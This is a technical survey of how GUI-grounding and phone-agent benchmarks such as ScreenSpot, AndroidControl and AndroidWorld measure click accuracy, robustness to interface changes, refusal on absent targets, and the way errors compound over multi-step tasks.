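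The 501 phone items in ScreenSpot-v2 would be enough to detect a large effect. If two conditions disagreed on 3% of the items, the uncertainty on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.03 / 501) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points either way. Narrowing it to one point would take about 1,150 items. The design also has a built-in check. Whenever a free reply in condition 2 already fits the format exactly, condition 3 should produce the same tap. If it doesn't, the serving software has changed something besides the set of allowed tokens.

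## What happens when the instruction or the screen is varied

ScreenSpot tests each target once, with one screenshot and one wording. A model that finds the bell icon when told to "open notifications" might miss it when asked for "the icon left of the cart", or when the phone is set to larger text. Researchers can test for this by keeping the same target, changing one feature of the instruction or the screen, and comparing the model's two answers.

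Using the same targets in both conditions makes the comparison fair. If the smaller-size condition used different targets, a lower score might only mean that those targets were harder to recognise at any size.

*GUI-Perturbed*, the web test in which Wang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, uses matched pairs for both instructions and screens. It has 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on websites. Mind2Web stores the pages themselves as well as pictures of them, so the researchers could alter a page, display it again in a browser and find the target's new box. Each step comes with four versions of the page:

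- the original
- a restyled page with a different look and shuffled buttons
- the page at 70% zoom
- the page with its text shrunk by up to a fifth

Each version has a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". This gives 3,120 items. The researchers reviewed every step by hand and kept only the steps where all four versions had a correct box and an unambiguous instruction.

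The three models tested are related. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with further training on GUI data, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with a final stage of training that rewarded accurate clicks.

### Naming a neighbour instead of the target

On the original pages, all three models did about as well with direct instructions as they do on ScreenSpot-v2. With relational instructions, their scores fell by 27 to 56 points. The figures for both instruction types are averages of runs with and without reasoning.

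| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct instructions | Relational instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 91.0% | 35.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 92.8% | 65.8% |

The ranking changed too. UI-TARS-1.5 is slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-VL on ScreenSpot-v2 but 10 points behind it on relational instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that training a model to imitate correct answers improves its matching of names to elements but weakens its spatial reasoning, and that rewarding accurate clicks restores some of that reasoning. The comparison covers only three models, and the training recipe for UI-TARS-1.5 is not public, so this is still a hypothesis.

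Ambiguous instructions could explain some of the drop. A program chose the nearest clickable element as the landmark, and despite the manual review, "the button above Email" might fit two buttons. But GTA1 found about two-thirds of the targets, so most instructions were clear enough to follow. Ambiguity therefore can't be the main reason UI-TARS-1.5 found only 35%.

A relational instruction also leaves out the target's name, so the model can't search the screen for matching words. This may explain part of the fall, separately from any difficulty with "above" and "left of". Some evidence comes from *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the desktop test OSWorld-G and also rewrote its instructions so that following them required almost no knowledge of the software. For example, a request to open the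 filter function became one for the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Accuracy generally rose, even though some of the new instructions described positions relative to other elements. Stating the position seems to help when the instruction also describes the target well, but to cause trouble when the model has nothing else to go on.

Models sometimes identify the correct target in their reasoning but click the wrong one. One model was asked to click the link to the left of "Side effects". Its reasoning correctly identified the link as "Interactions", but it then clicked a link on the right.

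### Saying the same thing in other words

Wording matters even when every version of the instruction describes the target clearly. *BiGrounder* measured this on the 564 items of OSWorld-G, using the simplified version of each instruction. GPT-4o wrote three alternatives to each one, and people checked that these were unambiguous and meant the same as the original. Each model then answered all four versions.

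| Model | Right with original wording | Right with at least one wording | Right with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 73.4% | 56.0% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 69.5% | 75.3% | 60.5% |

Qwen3-VL-4B's success depended on the wording of the instruction for 17.4% of the items. It found 65.3% of the targets with the original instruction, which would be its score on an ordinary test, but it missed about one in seven of those under at least one alternative wording. It found another 8.1% of all targets only when the instruction was reworded, and these would count as misses on an ordinary test.

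BiGrounder-4B is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained by writing paraphrased instructions for a known target and then trying to find the target from them. This training narrowed the gap between the last two columns from 17.4 to 14.8 points, while a version whose final training stage rewarded only its clicks had a gap of 16.3. The improvement from 17.4 to 14.8 is small, about 15 items out of 564. The gap also depends on the number of wordings, because each extra wording gives a model another chance to fail, so gaps from tests with different numbers of wordings are not comparable.

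### Accuracy can hold steady while answers change

Of the three changes to the page in *GUI-Perturbed*, only the 70% zoom consistently lowered accuracy.

| Model | Instruction | Original page | 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | direct | 86.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | relational | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | direct | 91.0% | 84.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | relational | 35.0% | 29.6% |
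| GTA1-7B | direct | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| GTA1-7B | relational | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Wang and colleagues ran 12 comparisons for each kind of change, one for every combination of model, instruction type and reasoning setting. The drop was statistically significant in nine of the comparisons for zoom, one for restyling and none for smaller text. They conclude that the models had memorised where things usually are at a fixed scale, and they saw models click whatever now occupied the target's old position. A simpler explanation for part of the loss is that a target at 70% zoom covers only 49% of its former area, so the same aiming error is more likely to miss it.

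Restyling looks harmless if one compares only the averages, but it changed many individual answers. Suppose b answers go from right to wrong, c go from wrong to right, and there are n pairs in total. Then

net loss in accuracy = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

If 20 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same even though 40 answers have flipped. The table combines the 12 comparisons, for a total of 4,680 pairs for each kind of change.

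| Change to the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| New style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Restyling flipped almost as many answers between right and wrong as zooming out did, but its gains and losses nearly cancelled. The net loss is more useful for comparing models, but the flip rate matters more to someone whose agent orders the same groceries every week, because a redesign of the shop's pages could break a tap even if average accuracy stayed the same. If a model's output is partly random, some answers might flip even when the page hasn't changed, so running the model twice on the original pages would provide a useful baseline.

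Restyling may have an effect even if the measured change isn't significant. When 15% of 390 pairs flip, the net change is uncertain by about 3.9 points either way, so a real loss of two points could easily go unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues also tried to fix this problem by training UI-TARS-1.5 on up to 25,000 examples, most of them from altered pages. The training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, and the zoom still lowered its score by 5 to 6 points. More extensive training might work better.

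All of these results come from web pages, so the numbers may not hold for phones. A phone app has no browser zoom, and its narrow screen usually holds fewer elements, which might make relational instructions easier to follow. On the other hand, a phone's settings menu has many switches that look the same except for the label beside them.

### Moving the target around the screen

*ScreenHaystack* varies only the target's position. It pasted an icon, such as a red star, into desktop screenshots and asked models to click it. It moved three kinds of icon through a 40-by-40 grid of positions on each of ten screenshots, for a total of 48,000 trials. Within each grid, the icon and the instruction stayed the same, so a model that could find the icon in one position should have found it in all of them.

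None of the five models did. The study counts a grid cell as part of a "blind zone" if the model's accuracy there is below 80%. The overall accuracy in the table is derived from the drops the study reports.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Share of screen in blind zones | Accuracy in blind zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 8.2% | 70.5% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 86% | 22.0% | 47.4% |
| GTA1-7B | 79% | 46.3% | 66.5% |
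| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 45.6% | 19.5% |

The weak regions differed between models. GTA1 and UI-TARS-1.5 had trouble towards the right of the screen, while Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle. Surprisingly, Qwen3-VL-32B was much worse at finding a red star than the smaller Qwen3-VL model. The prompt stated the image's size in pixels, but Qwen3-VL normally gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, so inconsistent units may be part of the reason.

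The blind zones also predicted failures on real targets. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B hit 52.9% of the targets outside its weakest fifth of the screen and 36.8% of those inside it. Targets in the two regions could differ in other ways, so the researchers moved the same targets across the boundary by sliding the whole screenshot and putting the part that fell off one edge back on the opposite edge. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Sliding them without crossing the boundary changed accuracy by less than a point, which rules out the sliding itself as the cause.

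Gaps in the training data can produce blind zones. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples that left out one patch of the screen, it was 77.4% accurate on a test covering the full screen. Adding examples in the missing patch raised accuracy to 94.1%. The benefit was smaller on real training data, where extra examples placed in the model's blind zones gave a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 61.5%, compared with 60.4% for the same number placed at random.

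Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, removed even the background and asked UI-TARS-1.5 to click a single coloured square on a plain grey image of 476 by 476 pixels. The model divides the image into a grid of 17 by 17 patches, and the square filled exactly one patch. They used five colours in each of the 289 positions, which made 1,445 images.

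The model hit the square in only 413 of the images (28.6%). In 837 images (57.9%) it clicked the patch directly below, and in another 76 it clicked two patches below. It assigned high probability to the digits it wrote, including the wrong ones. The clicks clustered near the centres of patches, whereas a simple scaling error would probably have scattered them across each patch.

Neo and colleagues then examined the network's middle layers and could read the square's true position from them to within 10 pixels. The model had therefore located the square, but the correct position was lost before the output. They suggest that the model may have learned from real interfaces that the click target tends to lie below the element that catches the eye, as a text field lies below its label.

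The same model scores about 90% on ScreenSpot-v2. One reason may be that most targets there are large enough for a tap with this error to land inside them. On the phone screenshot in the earlier example, a tap 28 pixels below the centre of the bell would still be inside its box. The coloured squares are also unlike anything a phone displays, so the study is better evidence of how a model can fail than of how often it does.

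### Targets that are not on the screen

Every item in ScreenSpot has a target, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would decline when the target is missing, as can happen when the user misremembers the app or the planner gives an instruction meant for a different screen.

OSWorld-G includes 54 instructions that can't be carried out on the screen shown, such as a request to open Firefox when there is no Firefox icon. In 2025, Xie and colleagues found that most models, including UI-TARS, UGround, Qwen2.5-VL and OpenAI's Operator, never declined these instructions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 21 of the 54 (38.9%). Xie and colleagues' own model, Jedi, declined only four, although they had trained it on more than 2.6 million mismatched pairs of instructions and screenshots to teach it to refuse. These items make up less than a tenth of the test, so a model that always clicks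 can still get a good overall score.

A larger test, GUI-HalluBench, gives different results. Zhang, Jing and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* and built it from 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese screens, about 42% of them from phones. Roughly 60% of the instructions describe something plausible that isn't on the screen. The rest describe an element that has a lookalike nearby, such as a tennis icon next to one for table tennis.

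| Model | Declined, English | Declined, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Jedi-7B | 43.5% | 39.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 41.1% | 38.1% |
| UGround-7B | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| SeeClick | 25.1% | 22.8% |

General-purpose models declined more often than most models specialised for GUIs, perhaps because GUI training consists largely of examples where clicking is correct. But UI-TARS-7B and UGround, which never declined on OSWorld-G, declined about 40% of the time on GUI-HalluBench, even though its prompt allows only coordinates as output and a model must disobey it to decline. The two tests differ in their screens, prompts and rules for recognising a refusal, and the published results don't show which difference explains the change.

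A test should also report how often the model declines when the target is there, because a model that declined every request would score 100% on absent targets and be useless. The lookalike items offer a partial check, since refusing one of them counts as an error. Fine-tuning that included 10,000 screens with similar traps raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate on English screens from 67.8% to 74.3%. Its accuracy on the lookalikes also rose, from 62.2% to 69.1%, so the model had not simply become more reluctant to answer.

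### Dark mode, large text and other phone settings

Phone owners often change how their screens look. Larger text pushes the lower rows of a menu down, dark mode reverses the contrast, and another language changes both the words and their length. *GlassGround* (2026) lists three controlled tests, *GUI-Perturbed*, *ScreenHaystack* and WinDeskGround, as examples of robustness research. The first two use web and desktop screens. WinDeskGround varies how windows overlap, which is mainly a desktop problem.

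The closest evidence for phones comes from tests of whole tasks. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, ran eight open agents on AndroidWorld's live tasks with and without disturbances. Some disturbances changed display settings (font size, colour theme, display density, screen orientation and regional formats), while others interrupted the task or interfered with the agent's taps. Across all disturbances combined, each agent's success rate fell by 13 to 36 points.

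Changes to the screen had the most uniform effect across agents. Agents often tapped where the element would have been in the normal layout, missed it, and tapped the same spot again. This resembles what Wang and colleagues saw when they zoomed out on web pages, and suggests the weakness isn't confined to browsers. But the category also includes half-loaded screens, and an agent can fail a task for reasons other than a misplaced tap, so the drop in task success doesn't show how much click accuracy fell.

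*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also changed text size and screen orientation in 35 live phone tasks. Its main result is that success fell by 14% to 79% in relative terms across seven agents, but five of those agents worked on websites rather than phones.

GUI-HalluBench allows a rough comparison between English and Chinese screens. GPT-4o found 47.2% of the lookalike targets on English screens and 44.8% on Chinese ones, while Qwen3-VL-8B found 62.2% and 64.4%. GUI-HalluBench interprets such differences as a sign that models do better in the main language of the company that built them. But with about 400 lookalike items in each language, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The Chinese screens also come from different apps, so the two sets aren't matched pairs.

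A matched test for phones would be straightforward to build. An emulator can show the same app screen in light and dark mode, at several text sizes and in several languages, and Android's view hierarchy can supply a first draft of each new target box for a person to correct. Differences that come from the user's history would be harder to cover. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that personalised apps show different people persistently different screens, so an agent may encounter different layouts for the same task on two people's phones, even if the model and settings are the same.

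## What recorded phone tasks add

A grounding test gives the model the next step, such as "open notifications". A phone owner is more likely to say "check whether my parcel has shipped" and leave the steps to the agent. Recorded-task tests measure how well a model chooses those steps and, like grounding tests, they can be run without a phone.

### From a demonstration to a test item

To build the tests, people carry out tasks on phones while software saves every screenshot and action. *Android in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes datasets that pair a screen with a single command, such as "click the menu button at the top left", from those that pair a goal with a whole sequence of screens and actions. Its own dataset is the second kind, with about 715,000 recordings of some 30,000 goals. Each goal has around 20 similar recordings, so Cheng and colleagues kept only one per goal when they tested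 SeeClick on the dataset.

AndroidControl is smaller but covers more apps. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) describes 15,283 recordings from 833 apps, averaging 5.5 steps each. Over a year, 20 annotators operated real Android phones through a web page that logged what they did. They first typed a goal, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". Before each action, they typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". They could choose from eight actions: click, long press, type, scroll, go home, go back, open an app by name, and wait.

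Evaluators turn a recording into a test by splitting it into steps. At each step the model receives the goal, the stored screenshot and usually a list of the actions so far, and proposes the next action. A program compares this action with what the human did. The next step shows the screen the human reached, whatever the model answered, so a mistake doesn't affect later screens.

### Scoring one step

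Li, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *GoClick*, define the step success rate as the share of steps where the model's action matches the recorded one in every detail. If aᵢ is the model's action at step i and rᵢ is the recorded action, then

step success rate = (1/N) × [match(a₁, r₁) + match(a₂, r₂) + … + match(a_N, r_N)]

where match is 1 if the action type and all its details agree, and 0 otherwise. A click has to land inside the target box. Typed text only has to be similar enough to the recorded text.

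Suppose the goal is to check on the parcel, the screen shows the shopping app's home page, and the human tapped the bell icon, whose bounding box is [930, 110, 1030, 210].

| Model's action | Action type | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| click (985, 161), on the bell | matches | inside the box | success |
| click (912, 67), just off the bell | matches | outside the box | failure |
| click (540, 1300), on "My orders" | matches | outside the box | failure |
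| scroll down | differs | – | failure |

The third action might have led to the parcel's status just as quickly, but the test has no way to find out.

For typed text, AndroidControl's usual rule is an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the recorded text, with recall, the share of the recorded words that the model typed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

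If the human searched for "running shoes size 9" and the model types "running shoes", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The step counts as a success even though the size is missing.

Papers usually report action-type and position accuracy alongside step success, as *SE-GA* (2026) does for AndroidControl. But they don't all judge positions the same way. Some follow Wu and colleagues' *OS-ATLAS* and accept any click up to 14% of the screen's width from the recorded point, which is 151 pixels on a screen 1080 pixels wide. If the human tapped the centre of the bell, the near miss at (912, 67) is 115 pixels away and counts as a hit. *GUI-Libra* criticises this rule because elements vary so much in size that a fixed distance is generous for some and strict for others.

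### Steps with nothing to locate

Li, Chen and Zhang also counted the steps that require the model to find an element. These make up 57.8% of steps in Android in the Wild and 55.6% in AndroidControl. The other steps are actions such as typing, scrolling, opening an app, going back or stopping. A model that located every element but got every other action wrong would have a step success rate of 55.6% on AndroidControl.

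The share of steps that require a screen location depends partly on which actions the test allows. An agent that can open an app by name doesn't need to locate its icon. Without that action, according to *GUI-Libra*, models typically scroll to reach the full list of apps, where they would then have to find the right icon.

These shares also limit how much step success can gain from better grounding. If click accuracy rises by g percentage points and nothing else changes, step success on AndroidControl rises by about 0.556 × g. In a *GoClick* experiment, GPT-4o got 14.0% of the clicks and 19.5% of all steps right when it chose both the action and the position. When it only described the target and a small grounding model found the position, the figures rose to 53.3% and 42.5%. The formula predicts a gain of about 22 points in step success, close to the actual gain of 23. Two more points of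 click accuracy, which would be a large lead on ScreenSpot-v2 today, would add only about one point of step success.

The small grounding model found 78.5% of the targets on ScreenSpot but reached 53.3% with GPT-4o on AndroidControl, probably because GPT-4o often described a different element from the one the human had tapped.

Errors on steps without a target can make whole tasks fail. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) tested several small models on recorded tasks and found that failures were concentrated in two actions, opening the app and declaring the task finished. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which finds about 90% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2, completed 7.7% of the tasks. When the researchers ignored those two actions, it completed 32.1%, and another small model, GUI-Owl-7B, went from 0% to 36.2%. Having fewer steps to get right makes any task easier, but accuracy on individual actions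 also rose. Im and colleagues suggest that the models had too little practice with these two actions, which each occur only once per task in the training data, while clicks occur many times.

### Told each step, or only the goal

AndroidControl's annotators described both the goal and every action, so the same recordings support two tests. Papers call them AndroidControl-Low, in which the model receives the description of the current step, and AndroidControl-High, in which it receives only the goal. *UI-TARS* (2025) describes the first as executing predefined actions and the second as planning them. In their original experiments, Li, Bishop and colleagues also gave the model the goal in the first test, to imitate an agent in which one model plans and another carries out the steps.

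Models do much worse with only the goal.

| Model | Measure | With step instructions | With only the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | grounding accuracy | 95.5% | 76.3% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | step success | 88.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | grounding accuracy | 93.3% | 67.7% |
| UI-AGILE-7B | step success | 77.6% | 60.6% |
| PaLM 2S, fine-tuned | step success | 86.6% | 71.5% |

The figures for GUI-Libra-8B and its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, come from 398 steps that the *GUI-Libra* team selected from AndroidControl. The PaLM 2S figures come from Li, Bishop and colleagues. The tests used different samples and scoring rules, so the figures are best compared within each row.

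For clicks, the setting with step instructions is almost the same as ScreenSpot, with one screenshot, one short command and one target. The scores are similar too. In *GUI-Libra*, Qwen3-VL-8B found 92.1% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2 and 93.3% on AndroidControl with step instructions. On AndroidControl, the model also has to choose the type of action, but that is obvious from an instruction such as "scroll down".

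Removing the step instructions doesn't change the screens or targets, so smaller icons or more crowded screens can't explain GUI-Libra-8B's 19-point drop. The model can find most of these elements when told which one to look for. "Grounding accuracy" is a slightly misleading name in the goal-only setting, because a model can locate a button accurately and still be marked wrong for choosing it. The drop measures how often the model chooses a different step from the human's, which includes both bad choices and valid alternatives.

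The PaLM 2S result supports this reading. The model received a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions instead of a screenshot, so it never had to find anything in an image, but its gap was still 15 points. The gap also grew in unfamiliar apps, because following instructions carried over better than working out what to do. On the full set of test recordings most like its training data, PaLM 2S scored 83.2% with step instructions and 70.8% with only the goal. In apps it had not seen during training, it scored 78.5% and 58.5%, so the gap widened from about 12 points to 20.

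### Does better grounding make a better agent?

When Cheng and colleagues introduced ScreenSpot, they claimed that better grounding correlates directly with better performance on agent tasks. They compared the ScreenSpot scores of several versions of SeeClick saved during training with the same versions' scores on Android in the Wild and two sets of web tasks. Versions that scored higher on ScreenSpot also scored higher on the other tasks.

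All those versions came from one model, so anything else it learned during training could have raised both kinds of score. A better test is their comparison of SeeClick with Qwen-VL, the model it was built from. They trained both on Android in the Wild, but only SeeClick had first been trained on grounding. SeeClick clicked correctly 66.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for Qwen-VL, and matched the human's action on 59.3% of steps, compared with 54.3%. Since 57.8% of the steps need a location, a nine-point gain in clicking should add about five points overall, as it did. But SeeClick scored slightly lower than Qwen-VL on the dataset's single-step tasks.

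*AMEX* (2024) reports that adding training data about what is on the screen improved an agent's results on AndroidControl by about 10% on average, and by more than 14% for clicks and long presses. Some of this gain may have come from having more data. But results still improved by about 2.5% when the researchers kept the amount of data constant by replacing some of the task recordings with screen-understanding examples.

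An experiment in *GUI-Libra* with stronger models had a less encouraging result. The researchers added 20,000 grounding examples to the final stage of training, which otherwise used steps from multi-step tasks.

| Model | Training | ScreenSpot-v2 | AndroidControl, step instructions | AndroidControl, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-4B | tasks only | 92.3% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GUI-Libra-4B | tasks and grounding | 94.6% | 84.9% | 61.3% |
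| GUI-Libra-8B | tasks only | 90.7% | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | tasks and grounding | 94.8% | 86.4% | 61.7% |

Grounding improved in both models, but three of the four AndroidControl scores fell. The scores changed by 6 to 16 steps out of 398, so some of the changes could be due to chance. Still, the results don't suggest that the extra grounding training helped overall.

The two findings are compatible. SeeClick started from a model that missed over 40% of its clicks, so better grounding could correct many errors. The GUI-Libra models already found more than 90% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2, and their errors on AndroidControl were mostly in choosing which step to take. SeeClick's correlation is good evidence that poor grounding holds an agent back, but it provides little evidence about whether improving grounding accuracy from 93% to 95% will help.

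### One recorded path among several

A recording contains one person's route through a task, and the test marks any other route wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that a phone tap outside the target box almost never has the same effect as the intended tap. But a tap with a different effect can still be a good next step, like tapping "My orders" in the parcel example. Li, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that AndroidControl gives no credit for alternative routes or for correcting a mistake, although their scoring accepts some equivalent actions.

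Im and colleagues counted the valid actions at each step of 508 tasks from four existing datasets. Two AI models proposed further valid actions for each step, and annotators added missing ones and removed wrong ones. Three annotators then checked each step, and the majority decided. Steps had 2.95 valid actions on average. If an agent picked one of three valid actions at random, an ordinary recorded-task test, which accepts only one action per step, would mark it wrong two times out of three.

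They then ran one agent, M3A with GPT-4.1, on tasks from AndroidWorld and judged it in four ways.

| Method | Task success |
|---|---|
| Recorded tasks, one accepted action per step | 16.2% |
| Recorded tasks, all annotated valid actions accepted | 34.0% |
| Live tasks, automatic check | 30.6% |
| Live tasks, human judges | 32.3% |

Accepting only the recorded action halved the agent's score, but accepting all valid actions brought it close to the human judges' figure. Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but the number appears to reflect only how close the two averages are. There is evidence that the methods agreed on fewer than 94.72% of the tasks. On tasks with the most crowded screens, the agent scored 47.9% with multiple accepted actions, while the human judges put its live success at 17.4%.

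The researchers attribute this overestimate to the test always taking the next screen from the original recording, even after an agent chooses a valid alternative. The recording tends to follow the shortest route, so an agent that chooses a longer one never has to deal with the harder screens it would have reached. The test also can't show whether an agent would notice a mistake and go back.

*UItron* (2025) compares recorded and live results for tasks in popular Chinese apps.

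| Model | Task success, recorded | Task success, live |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Scores on the recorded tasks are low because a task counts only if every step matches the recording. UI-TARS-1.5-7B matched 77.4% of individual steps. If each task had five steps and errors were independent, it would complete 0.774⁵, or about 28%, of tasks, close to the 29.3% it achieved. In the live test, a model could take another route or recover from a mistake, and the paper attributes the higher scores to this.

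However, the recorded and live scores aren't directly comparable. There were 109 recorded tasks but only 86 live ones, because the researchers removed tasks with problems such as failed logins. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's recorded score corresponds to about 32 successes. If all of those were among the 86 remaining tasks, its recorded score on them would be 37%, nearly as high as its live score. GPT-4o judged the live runs, and may have accepted some that an exact match would have rejected. The live test also used versions of the two UItron models that had additional training. MobiBench's comparison is stronger evidence that recordings underestimate agents, because it used the same agent and task instructions throughout and had people check the live runs.

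Faulty recordings also lower the scores. *GUI-Libra* estimates that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps have the wrong action type or position. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-32B to remove steps whose recorded action didn't fit the step instruction, which reduced a sample of 500 steps to 398. The model may also have removed some difficult but correct steps, so the true error rate could be lower.

Very high scores in the goal-only setting need an explanation when steps have several valid actions and this many labels are faulty. *UItron* reports that its 72-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.8% of AndroidControl's steps with step instructions and 92.4% with only the goal, while UI-TARS-72B fell from 91.3% to 74.7%. UItron-72B may be better at planning, but to score this high it would also have to match one particular person's choice almost every time. It may have learned the habits of AndroidControl's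 annotators, which would help less in a live app.

Researchers still use recordings because live tests are hard to run on the apps people use most. *PersonalAlign* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to their users, relied mainly on recorded tasks for this reason. Privacy and security restrictions keep many everyday apps from running on emulators, so its live tests needed physical phones. A person also had to inspect every run to decide whether the agent had done what the user wanted.

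## Whether grounding scores predict success on live phone tasks

In a live test, unlike a recorded one, each tap changes what the agent has to do next. A wrong tap can open the wrong app or change a setting, and an unusual sequence of actions earns full credit if it reaches the right end state. Live tests are therefore a better check on whether an agent with a high grounding score is useful on a phone.

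### How AndroidWorld tests an agent

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used live test for phones. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps, which run on an emulated Pixel 6. A typical task is to send a text message to a given number. Each run uses a new number and message, and after the agent finishes, the test checks the phone's message database for the right message. For a timer, it checks the list of elements on the screen. Some tasks have two parts, such as turning on WiFi and opening an app, and an agent that completes only one scores half.

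Every AndroidWorld task starts with the same app versions and the clock set to 15:34 on 15 October 2023. The apps need no login and keep their data on the phone, so a program can inspect the result. This rules out tasks such as checking on a parcel in a shopping app. *Coati* (2026) counts 61 easy tasks, 36 medium and 19 hard. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld varies details such as names and dates, but doesn't systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps.

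In 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80.0%. Several models now exceed that human rate. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6.1-Sol at 90.5% and Qwen3.8-Max at 85.3%, and *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for its own agent.

These scores depend heavily on the setup. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) reran many published agents, testing some both on an ordinary emulator and in a Docker container, a packaged copy of the test environment.

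| Agent | Reported by its developer | Emulator | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 54.3% | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 69.8% | 66.4% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 61.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9% | – | 54.3% |
| FinalRun | 97.4% | – | 71.6% |

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B completed 56 tasks in one environment and 27 in the other. FinalRun is a framework that can use different models, so its gap may simply be because its developers used a stronger model than Gemini Flash 3.0, which Lim and colleagues used. Even so, a grounding score can't predict AndroidWorld results to within a few points if two runs of the same model can differ by 10 or more.

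### How small errors add up

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right sounds reliable, but a task takes many steps. Suppose a task needs n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Then

task success = pⁿ

At 95% per step, ten steps succeed 60% of the time and twenty steps 36%. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

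task success = [p + (1 − p) × r]ⁿ

If it repairs four errors in five, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and ten steps succeed about 90% of the time.

| Steps right | 10 steps, no repair | 20 steps, no repair | 10 steps, 4 in 5 errors repaired | 20 steps, 4 in 5 errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 90% | 82% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 94% | 89% |
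| 99% | 90% | 82% | 98% | 96% |

An agent with 95% accuracy that repairs four out of five of its errors leaves 1% of its steps wrong, the same as an agent with 99% accuracy that repairs none. Single-step grounding tests can't measure this ability to repair errors because they don't execute the agent's actions.

Click accuracy affects only the steps that need a location, which make up 55.6% of steps in AndroidControl. At that share, an agent with 95% click accuracy that made no other kind of mistake would complete about 75% of ten-step tasks, even if it never recovered from a wrong click.

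MedSPOT, the test on medical software, applies the strict version of this rule to grounding. Each task is a sequence of targets, and scoring stops at the first miss, so a model that misses the first target gets no credit for the later ones, even if it could have found them all. This shows how quickly misses add up, but it is harsher than real phone use, where a user or agent can often press the back button and try again.

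The independence assumption fails partly because tasks differ in difficulty, which makes errors cluster. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its apps and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average is 95%, but it completes 67% of ten-step tasks instead of the 60% expected if every step had an independent 95% chance of success. The completion rate is higher because many of the agent's errors fall in tasks that already contain another error.

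Errors also repeat. If a tap misses and the screen doesn't change, the model receives almost the same input and is likely to tap the same place again. He and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B on phone tasks and looked for cases where it repeated an action at least three times in a row without changing the screen. This happened in 12 of the 116 tasks in an average run of AndroidWorld.

An error can also make the following steps harder. Lim and colleagues replayed failed attempts to just before or just after the first error and let other agents take over from there. The table shows how many of the 65 tasks each agent then completed.

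| Agent | Starting just before the error | Starting just after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 | 16 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 27 | 16 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 31 | 24 |
| MobileRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | 41 | 42 |

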